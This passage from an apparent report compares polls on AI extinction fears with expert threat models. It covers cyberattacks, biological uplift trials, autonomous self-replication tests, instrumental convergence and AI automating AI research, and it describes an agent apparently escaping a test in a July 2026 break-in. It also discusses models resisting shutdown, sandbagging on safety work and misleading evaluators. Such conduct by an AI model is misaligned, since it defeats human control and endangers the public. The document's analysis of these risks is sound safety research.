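YouGov gave respondents a list of 11 possible causes of extinction. They chose nuclear war most often (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and "robots / artificial intelligence" (16%). The death of the bees (11%), zombies (3%) and aliens (2%) ranked lower.

The list presents AI, pandemics and nuclear war as separate causes, which creates the same problem as Elsey and Moss's categories. A respondent who feared an AI-assisted pandemic could tick "a pandemic", which would leave out the AI, or "robots / artificial intelligence", which would leave out the virus. Someone who ticked both would be indistinguishable from someone with two separate fears. The share who think AI will be involved in causing extinction could be much larger than 16%, but YouGov's figures don't show whether it is.

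Limiting people to three choices also forces some of them to leave causes out, though less often than one might expect. YouGov's percentages add up to about 2.3 causes per person who gave an answer. Many people could have added AI without dropping another cause but did not, so they presumably did not think it was among the most likely causes.

Others may have left AI out because they chose other items on the list instead. Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but 56% of Democrats picked climate change and only 12% of Republicans did. Democrats were the more worried party when people rated AI on its own. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, in a poll for The Economist on September 18–21, 2026. Elsey and Moss suggested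 the same explanation for Reform UK's voters. The explanation is tentative in the American case, because chance could produce much of a six-point gap between groups of that size, and Democrats may have become more worried in the 13 months between the polls.

Questions about policy show the effect of the options more plainly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about an immediate pause in development until safety is proven, and just under two-thirds supported it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, because 47% preferred slowing down, which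 the other two polls had not offered. Support for stopping roughly halved as the alternatives improved. The polls were taken up to a year apart, but concern about AI did not fall in that time, so timing is unlikely to explain the drop.

### Prompted and unprompted answers compared

Pew's open-ended answers from June 2025 are the best starting point. The table compares the share of all adults who gave each reason with responses to the closest closed questions from 2026. Different pollsters asked the closed questions, in different words and at least eight months later, so only large differences are meaningful.

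| Danger | Unprompted (Pew, June 2025) | Prompted (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human skills and connections | 15% | 40% expect AI to harm education and skills (Annenberg) |
| Unreliable information | 10% | 51% expect AI to harm the accuracy of news and online information (Annenberg) |
| Loss of control | 10% | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people (CBS News) |
| Misuse | 6% | 52% worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents (Quinnipiac) |

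Prompting raises the figures for all four worries, everyday and alarming alike. Neither jobs nor privacy was among the four main reasons that Pew described, but 58% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to harm jobs and 69% expected it to harm privacy. A low unprompted share therefore does not mean that people dismiss a danger. The unprompted figures for misuse and loss of control are low partly because pollsters ask for a main reason and people give only one or two.

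The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Pew asked the open question only of people who rated AI's risks high. But even if everyone else had named each worry at the same rate, loss of control would rise only to 17% and misuse to 11%, far below the prompted figures.

The gap already existed in 2023, so the news in 2026 does not explain it either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives said in 2023 that they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. In April of that year, the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name possible causes of human extinction without giving them a list, and 12% mentioned AI. Both questions concern the same outcome in the same country and year, but the figure is more than three times as high when the question names AI.

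Prompted answers can overstate people's worry about AI, because it is easy to tell a pollster that you are "somewhat concerned", and a person who had never thought about AI and extinction before the call has no settled view to report. But people don't agree to everything, as the 3% for zombies shows, and their answers about AI are fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its waves, and their forecasts of AI's impact on the country, given about four months apart, had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean perfectly consistent answers). Views on extinction may be less stable, since most people have had less reason to form them.

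"The public rarely pictures this" is therefore a claim about what comes to mind. Polls show that many people accept the dangers of loss of control, hacking and misuse in general once they hear them named, so people leave these out of open survey answers mostly because they don't think of them. For AI-assisted biological weapons, self-copying and resource acquisition, the claim rests on open answers alone, which don't show that the public would find these pathways implausible.

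People can say yes to a danger on a pollster's list without having any idea how it would unfold. The polls therefore don't contradict the finding from open answers that people seldom describe the steps between AI and catastrophe.

### Concern from 2023 to late 2026

General unease about AI has grown slowly and unevenly since 2023. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year before, a difference within the margin of error. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults.

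Specific worries grew faster. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users.

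Fear of extinction rose mainly on the left. YouGov's figure for liberals went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the figure for conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Politico's poll from the same month shows a smaller divide, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, which may have led some of his supporters to dismiss them too, or some of his opponents to take them more seriously.

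General measures of opinion about AI changed little after the July 2026 break-in. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of adults held that view in February. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But the August figure was 36% and the margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance.

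The Existential Risk Observatory did record a ten-point rise after December 2025 in the share of people who named AI as a cause of extinction without a prompt. Together with YouGov's trend, this suggests that many of the people who now name AI already accepted the danger in 2023 and have since started to think of it unprompted. The Observatory's samples are too small to be sure, and it surveyed different people each time.

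Even if the rise is real, the break-in was only one of several possible causes. A researcher had publicly quit Anthropic in September over the risk of extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of those calls. According to The Express Tribune, about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. To separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about extinction in June, August and late September.

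Concern about AI had not made it a leading political issue by the summer. In The Argument's June poll, people who thought extinction from AI was likely outnumbered those who named AI a top issue by more than four to one. The 6% figure for AI as a top issue may be out of date, because the poll came before the break-in and before the midterm campaign, in which the data centres that run AI became a prominent issue in major races. People who think a catastrophe is likely may still vote on prices or health care because they think it is far off or that no politician could prevent it. Neither party currently gains much from the issue, as few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either was better at handling AI.

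Voters who put AI first may be thinking of something other than extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI was losing his job. He could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on the interstate, loading and unloading. He described an actor, a means, a sequence of steps and a harm, which is more detail than most people give when they say that AI might end humanity.

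## The pathways in expert threat models

Specialists try to describe AI catastrophes in detail, which is difficult because nobody has seen one happen. They have published these descriptions in taxonomies of risk, scientific reviews, and the safety frameworks that AI companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

### How specialists sort the dangers

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They listed five ways a dangerously powerful system could come into use. Developers might fail to coordinate, fail to notice how powerful the system was, fail to notice that it had the wrong goals, lose it against their will, or release it on purpose. Only the last requires someone with bad intentions. They also listed social conditions that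 raise the danger, including "human enfeeblement", which resembles the weakening of human skills that Pew's respondents mentioned most.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorted the dangers into four causes. In malicious use, people set out to cause harm with AI. In an AI race, companies or armed forces feel compelled to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to them. Organisational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts at organisations that handle AI carelessly or silence staff who object. Rogue AI covers the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people, including agents that only appear to be under control. Kauk used these four causes as the options he gave to chatbots.

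For their AI Risk Repository, first released in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected more than 700 risks from 43 earlier classifications. They recorded whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use. They also sorted the risks by subject, and Saeri and colleagues based the 24 risks they asked experts to rate on those subject categories.

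Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with chatbots making things up. The word "malfunction" is awkward for a lay audience because the people FrameWorks interviewed already thought of machine failure as a glitch that someone can repair.

Company frameworks are narrower. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. A typical framework sets capability thresholds and commits the company to add safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity,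 and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research together with misalignment. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings and updates the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

| Route | Sources with a chapter, category or threshold for it | Sources that include it in something broader |
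|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Bengio and colleagues; OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Hendrycks and colleagues (AI race); MIT repository (weapons and cyberattacks) |
| Biological weapons, usually grouped with chemical ones | Bengio and colleagues; OpenAI; Google DeepMind; Anthropic | Hendrycks and colleagues (malicious use); MIT repository (weapons and cyberattacks) |
| Autonomous replication and resource acquisition | None | Bengio and colleagues (loss of control); Hendrycks and colleagues (malicious use, rogue AI); MIT repository (dangerous capabilities) |
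| AI that automates AI research | OpenAI; Google DeepMind; Anthropic | Bengio and colleagues (loss of control); MIT repository (dangerous capabilities) |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | Bengio and colleagues; Google DeepMind | Hendrycks and colleagues (malicious use); MIT repository (influence at scale) |

OpenAI explains its short list of tracked capabilities in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Those criteria exclude much of what worries the public. Job losses and fading skills happen gradually, and a chatbot that gives wrong answers does little damage at any one time.

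The company frameworks also leave out two of the four causes that Hendrycks and colleagues named, the AI race and careless organisations. A company can test whether its model finds flaws in software, but it has no comparable test for whether competition will tempt its managers to skip a safeguard. The AI professional who told Field that the danger was "evil corporations" rather than evil AI was therefore pointing to a risk that appears in a specialist taxonomy but not in the companies' frameworks.

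These lists are still changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its main framework too.

### Breaking into essential systems

Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a chain of steps in which attackers study a target, find a weakness, break in, secure lasting access, and then steal, alter or destroy something. A gang that wants a ransom can stop at one company, but to cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to disable services that people's lives depend on, such as electricity, water or hospitals, in many places at once or for longer than people can cope.

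Until recently, the number of skilled people limited how many targets attackers could hit. Bengio and colleagues point out that full automation would remove that limit. An attacker could then work on hundreds of targets at once, so AI could turn a familiar crime into a disaster without any new kind of attack.

By the end of 2025, when the evidence in their review stops, AI systems were already good at finding software flaws and writing malicious code. They were bad at long operations, in which they lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and stalled on simple errors. They have since improved at this. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding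 each step.

Defenders can stop an attack at several stages, but the best stage to do so depends on who is attacking. If criminals use a commercial AI service, the provider can detect the misuse and suspend the account. Security researchers have found experimental malware that requests new code from an AI service while it runs, and it stops working once the provider cuts it off. Neither measure helps against attackers who download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own machines. If the attacker is an AI agent that has escaped from a test, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, there is no criminal's account to suspend, so the developer has to isolate and monitor the agent.

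OpenAI's thresholds reflect this double role, in which skill at finding and exploiting flaws can lead to misuse or to loss of control. According to the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against outside misuse and, when the company uses a model widely in-house, probably safeguards against misalignment as well.

Other protections work against any attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* blames insecure software, weak access controls, and underfunded maintenance and recovery, all decades-old problems. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may help defenders more than attackers because defenders can find and fix flaws before the strongest tools spread.

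The main dispute about cyberattacks is whether AI would give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders. The same AI system that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the owner, who can then repair it. But attackers can tolerate tools that often fail, while a hospital or power company needs to know that an AI tool won't break the system it is supposed to protect. Bengio and colleagues note that no standard method exists for assuring this.

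The step from intrusion to mass death is the least developed part of this pathway. Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of an attack in detail but say little about how many people would die if one succeeded. Deaths would come indirectly, from failed hospital equipment, lost heating or undrinkable water, and their number would depend on how fast engineers restored service.

### Helping someone make a biological weapon

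In the biological pathway, a person or group that wants to cause an outbreak uses an AI system as a tutor. They have to plan, obtain materials, produce a working pathogen and release it, and the disease then has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it. The AI system can help by gathering scattered information, adapting it to their situation, and answering questions when an experiment fails. It may also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually learn through lab work.

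Uplift counts only what AI adds to other available help, so a chatbot that repeats public information provides almost none, even if the transcript looks alarming. Uplift also depends on the other steps in the chain leading to harm.

Suppose an attack has four steps and a determined amateur has a 50% chance of getting through each. These figures are invented, and they assume that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. An AI system that makes success at one step certain doubles this to 12.5%, while one that raises the chance at every step to 75% multiplies it by five, to about 32%. If suppliers of genetic material then cut the chance of getting past their checks to 10%, the total falls to about 4%, below the original 6%.

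This is why specialists argue about which steps AI helps with, and why the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought blocking jailbreaks and screening DNA orders would together cancel most of the added risk. Some experts think the physical steps, such as getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out delicate procedures, still stop most novices. Bengio and colleagues also describe a debate over whether AI might turn novices into capable attackers or mainly make trained scientists faster. There are far more novices than trained scientists, but novices have more steps at which they could fail.

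Besides chatbots, the route includes specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins, molecules and even the genomes of simple viruses. AI agents can now operate some of these tools from plain-language instructions, so people with less training can use them. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. Nobody can withdraw a tool that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a commercial chatbot can refuse requests.

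The end harm is an epidemic, possibly from a pathogen worse than anything in nature. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new weapons, which it revised in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log. Some of the best protections work after a pathogen is released and don't involve AI, such as disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that are effective against many viruses.

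The public has had little chance to learn the steps between AI and a pandemic caused by biological weapons, partly because researchers deliberately hold back details that might help an attacker. Some studies could also breach national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers often test AI systems on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and companies sometimes withhold results altogether. A lay account that jumps from "AI" to "pandemic" therefore resembles much of what specialists are willing to publish, whereas a curious reader can look up the missing steps for cyberattacks and loss of control.

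### An AI system that copies itself and pays its way

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines the July 2026 break-in as one possible route to loss of control. The panel, a group of 40 experts convened by the United Nations, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Autonomous replication mostly concerns capability and environment, and the table lists its usual steps.

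| Step | What the AI system must be able to do | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its operator's control | Get past the limits on its computer and copy the files that make it up | The developer, by isolating the system and guarding those files |
| Obtains money or access | Earn, steal or talk people into giving it money; pass identity checks | Banks, payment companies and cloud providers |
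| Runs copies elsewhere | Set up software on unfamiliar computers without help | Cloud providers that notice odd customers |
| Survives attempts to remove it | Hide, move, and repair itself when something breaks | Providers and governments acting together, often across borders |
| Uses its position | Pursue a goal that conflicts with people's interests | Whoever runs the systems that it tries to enter |

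Someone could take the first step by deliberately releasing an AI system, without any escape. Hendrycks and colleagues listed this under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues add that some people might free an AI system because they have grown attached to it or think restricting it is wrong. Developers of open-weight models also let anyone copy the files, although someone still has to run the model and give it a task.

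Copies then have to pay for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one copy costs $100 a day to run and earns $110. Ten copies produce a surplus of $100 a day, which pays for an eleventh. The population grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. If cloud providers find and delete a tenth of the copies every day, the population slowly shrinks instead. The route therefore depends on how fast the copies earn money and how fast people remove them. Somebody who pictures one unstoppable machine has no reason to think of either. Earning money could be harder than it sounds, since the copies would compete with legitimate AI services that don't have to hide.

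Replication does no great harm by itself. The danger is that people could no longer switch the system off, which would make any other harm it caused, such as an attack on infrastructure, much harder to end. This is probably one reason replication has no category of its own in any of these sources, and why Bengio and colleagues list it among the capabilities that matter for loss of control, alongside deception, persuasion, planning, and awareness of being tested.

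The risk from an AI system depends as much on its environment as on its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues point to three features of the setting where a system is deployed: how critical the systems it touches are, what it can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. For example, an agent with a company's cloud password and a budget can start new servers, while a customer-service chatbot can't. Operators can therefore interrupt this pathway with ordinary measures such as a spending limit, though each one also makes the agent less useful.

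### Why a system would bother

People who doubt a takeover often ask what motive an AI would have, and why a computer program would care whether it is running. The usual answer is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012.

The argument takes few assumptions. A system has a goal that requires action over time. Switching the system off usually prevents it from reaching that goal, while money, computing power and access usually help. A system that plans well enough will account for both facts, so it will have a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources whatever its goal is, even if that is proving theorems or selling shoes. It doesn't need to fear death, just as a chess program doesn't need to love its queen to protect it.

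Counting gives a rough idea of how general this is. Suppose a system could bring about any of ten final states of the world, and it is switched off in one of them. If its favourite state were chosen at random, there would be a nine in ten chance that reaching it required the system to stay on. With a hundred states, and the system still switched off in only one, the chance would be 99 in 100.

Critics object that an AI's goals are not drawn at random, because developers train systems to help people, finish tasks and stop when told. A system that really wants to stop when told has no reason to resist. Resisting is also risky, since an agent that people catch hiding from them is likely to lose everything it wanted. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen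 desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and keeping options open, but not towards gathering resources as such. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

Defenders reply that training doesn't reliably produce the goal that developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. The argument applies quite well to a system that has learned to finish tasks but has only roughly learned to accept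 interruption. Commercial pressure encourages developers to build such systems, because customers pay for agents that overcome obstacles over long periods.

The reply supports a weaker claim than the one critics attack. It shows that a capable, long-running agent with slightly wrong goals may have reason to get around its overseers, but not that the agent would find a takeover worthwhile. That depends on how strongly it pursues its goals and on its chances of success. Most of the dispute now concerns how well developers can train a system to accept correction, which the abstract argument can't settle.

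Lay accounts rarely include anything like instrumental convergence. Some people imagine a human motive, such as resentment or a wish to rule, while others look for a motive, find none, and dismiss the danger. The survey respondent who said that AI lacked a motive because it had no emotions had thought the question through further than most. Instrumental convergence is an answer to that objection, but someone can understand it, as Gallow does, and remain unpersuaded that catastrophe is likely.

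### AI that builds its successors

AI companies could cause harm without intending to by using their own models to do AI research. Managers want to have better products before their competitors do, so they give AI systems a growing share of the programming, then the experiments, then the choice of which experiments to run. Each model helps build a stronger one. OpenAI tracks this as "AI self-improvement" and warns that it could create new challenges for human control.

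Oversight may fail because it takes time. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new model, and each generation of AI cuts the time for the next by a third. The first five models would take 12 months, 8 months, about 5 months, under 4 months and about 10 weeks. If outside experts need three months to examine a model properly, the fifth model would be ready before they finished examining the fourth. These figures are illustrative, but any safety process of fixed length would have the same problem if development kept accelerating.

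Development might not keep accelerating. AI research also needs computing power, data and electricity, and writing code faster doesn't build data centres. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of such bottlenecks, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. This route to catastrophe depends on the last possibility, or something close to it.

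This pathway also depends on something going wrong inside the faster process. A company might miss a flaw that a slower review would have caught. More worryingly, a misaligned model might do its research dishonestly. It could sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) on the work meant to make its successors safe, or it could influence their training. People would then be relying on an untrustworthy system to check the next one. The end harm is a system, or a group of them, that is powerful enough to act against people's wishes and that nobody understands well enough to correct.

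Anthropic's *Risk Report* is one of the most explicit published attempts to argue that this won't happen with current models. It breaks the case into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Another claim concerns acts spread across so many pieces of work that no single one looks suspicious. The main virtue of a written threat model is that anyone who disagrees can point to the claim they reject.

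The company also concludes that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of them than through customers' use. On an AI company's internal network, models have the widest permissions and outsiders know the least about what is happening. Most lay accounts place the danger outside AI companies, in robots, chatbots or armies.

The company therefore controls most of the stopping points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training runs. OpenAI describes a full safety case, the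 kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now.

Others would take part of the decision away from companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would give the examiners in the example above roughly the time they lacked. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that the rule would slow, and his proposal responds to the race that Hendrycks and colleagues described. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds computing overhead of about 20%, and a company that accepts this while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage.

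### What the routes have in common

An AI system doesn't need a body in any of the four routes. It works through accounts, passwords, code, messages, payments and rented servers, as an office worker might. People do any physical work, such as an aspiring terrorist working in a laboratory or a technician installing a server for what seems to be an ordinary customer. These activities don't make a memorable image, which may be partly why people seldom describe them without a prompt. They also make catastrophe harder to distinguish from everyday crime. The man who told Pew that he feared stolen identities was worried about something an AI system could use to get past a cloud provider's checks.

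The pathways don't require a conscious machine either. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they add that their definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious or feel anything. This lets them test for deception without first settling whether AI is conscious. A layperson who is certain that AI will never feel anything can likewise ask whether it produces false beliefs.

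In expert threat models, the malice comes from people. The biological pathway requires someone who wants mass death, and many versions of the cyber pathway require someone who wants destruction or money. When AI acts on its own, specialists assume only that its goal doesn't quite match what people wanted. In a Quinnipiac poll, about two in five of those who chose between autonomous agents and misuse by humans picked autonomous agents. They might be surprised by how little malice that scenario requires, but the poll didn't measure this.

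People can intervene at the intermediate steps of a threat model. A supplier can screen an order, a bank can refuse an account, and an engineer can separate a power station's controls from the internet. Someone who pictures AI leading straight to extinction, with no steps between, has only two remedies, stopping AI altogether or hoping that somebody can switch it off. These are close to the options that pollsters offer most often.

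Detail can also make a threat model more persuasive than its evidence justifies. Adding a step to a story can't make it more likely, but psychologists have found since the 1980s that people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely. The vague fear that AI could somehow end humanity is less useful for deciding what to do, but it is at least as likely to come true as any one of the four routes, because it covers all of them and any that specialists haven't thought of.

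## What tests and incidents show about those pathways

Specialists split each pathway into steps that others can test one at a time. Researchers have tested steps in the pathways for biological weapons, hacking and self-copying. In July 2026, a group of AI agents took several of the steps against a real company.

Testing the steps of a pathway separately is better for ruling the pathway out than for confirming it. A model that fails a necessary step can't complete the pathway without help, but one that passes every step might still fail to carry them out in sequence while people try to stop it.

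### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biological uplift comes from the trial whose result Parry and colleagues asked specialists to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

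Only nine people, four of them with chatbots, completed the three core tasks, so chance could hide a large effect. The result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. It rules out the possibility that the chatbots of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists, but not that they doubled the very small number of novices who succeed.

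The chatbot group tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the chatbot group had a higher success rate than the other group on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with chatbots and 55% without. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

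Participants who had chatbots found them less helpful as the weeks went by, partly because the chatbots often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Chatbots helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices on written questions and coding problems in biology. Those with chatbots were right about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The two groups did equally well on one test, which asked for long answers about virology. The contrast with the laboratory results supports the specialists who think hands-on skill is still the main obstacle for novices.

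Neither study covers the whole route. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention, and participants did not have to release anything. But a determined group could share the work and take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The chatbots tested are more than a year old, and repeating the trial with late-2026 models might well find more uplift.

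### Attacks on simulated networks

The first results for hacking looked similar. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the American research organisation RAND asked people of different skill levels to carry out three complete attacks and gave half of them access to AI tools. The tools included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from the summer of 2025. In general, the number of people who completed an attack did not differ significantly between those with the tools and those without.

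AI systems working alone have since improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks to test them: a company network that takes 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further when they had more computing power per attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

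A few months later, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both attacks. It completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10. These results make Bengio and colleagues' finding that AI systems were bad at long operations out of date.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, which would roughly triple it in a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded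 that trend too.

The simulations are easier than a real attack in some respects. The AI system starts with a foothold inside the network, and AISI notes that no defenders respond and that the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that some models can complete dozens of steps in sequence without a person's guidance, but not that they could do so against a well-defended power company. The industrial simulation also ends once the attack is complete. How many people would be hurt afterwards depends on engineers and backup systems that the simulation leaves out.

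Open-weight models partly determine how quickly criminals could get the same ability. In 2025, AISI found that these models lagged six to ten months behind the best commercial ones at hacking tasks. The lag has since narrowed, but AISI says open-weight developers may not match the latest jump as quickly.

### Copying, paying and staying hidden

AISI's *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's files, getting money or computing power, installing copies on other machines, and keeping them running. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks that use simulated banks, cloud providers and other services. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

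That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time passes the 50% mark. This scoring makes sense for an early warning, since a system might need to escape only once, but it shows little about whether a copy could keep itself running for months.

The models in this test were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but bad at passing banks' identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. In AISI's tests from the third quarter of 2025, models were also better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on machines and staying there. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two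 years. AISI still thought replication unlikely to succeed in the real world, and had no evidence at the time that models were attempting it spontaneously.

Black and colleagues designed RepliBench to provide reassurance when models fail it, since a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate. The benchmark becomes less informative as models improve, because a high score leaves open whether a model can replicate. AISI says that even a perfect score would not prove that it could.

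Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack* tested AI agents that had to break into another computer, install a model there and start it running, all in one run. The target machines were part of the test and had known weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier the success rate was 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Some copies then broke into more machines and installed copies of their own.

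Claude Opus 4.6, however, installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of itself, because Anthropic does not publish the files that make up Claude. The copies would therefore have Qwen's abilities, and versions of Qwen succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts. The strongest models are the best at starting such a chain, but it is also harder to get hold of their files.

The copies in the experiment did not have to cover their own running costs or survive attempts to delete them. Published tests have measured those two abilities only in simulations or not at all.

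### The break-in at Hugging Face

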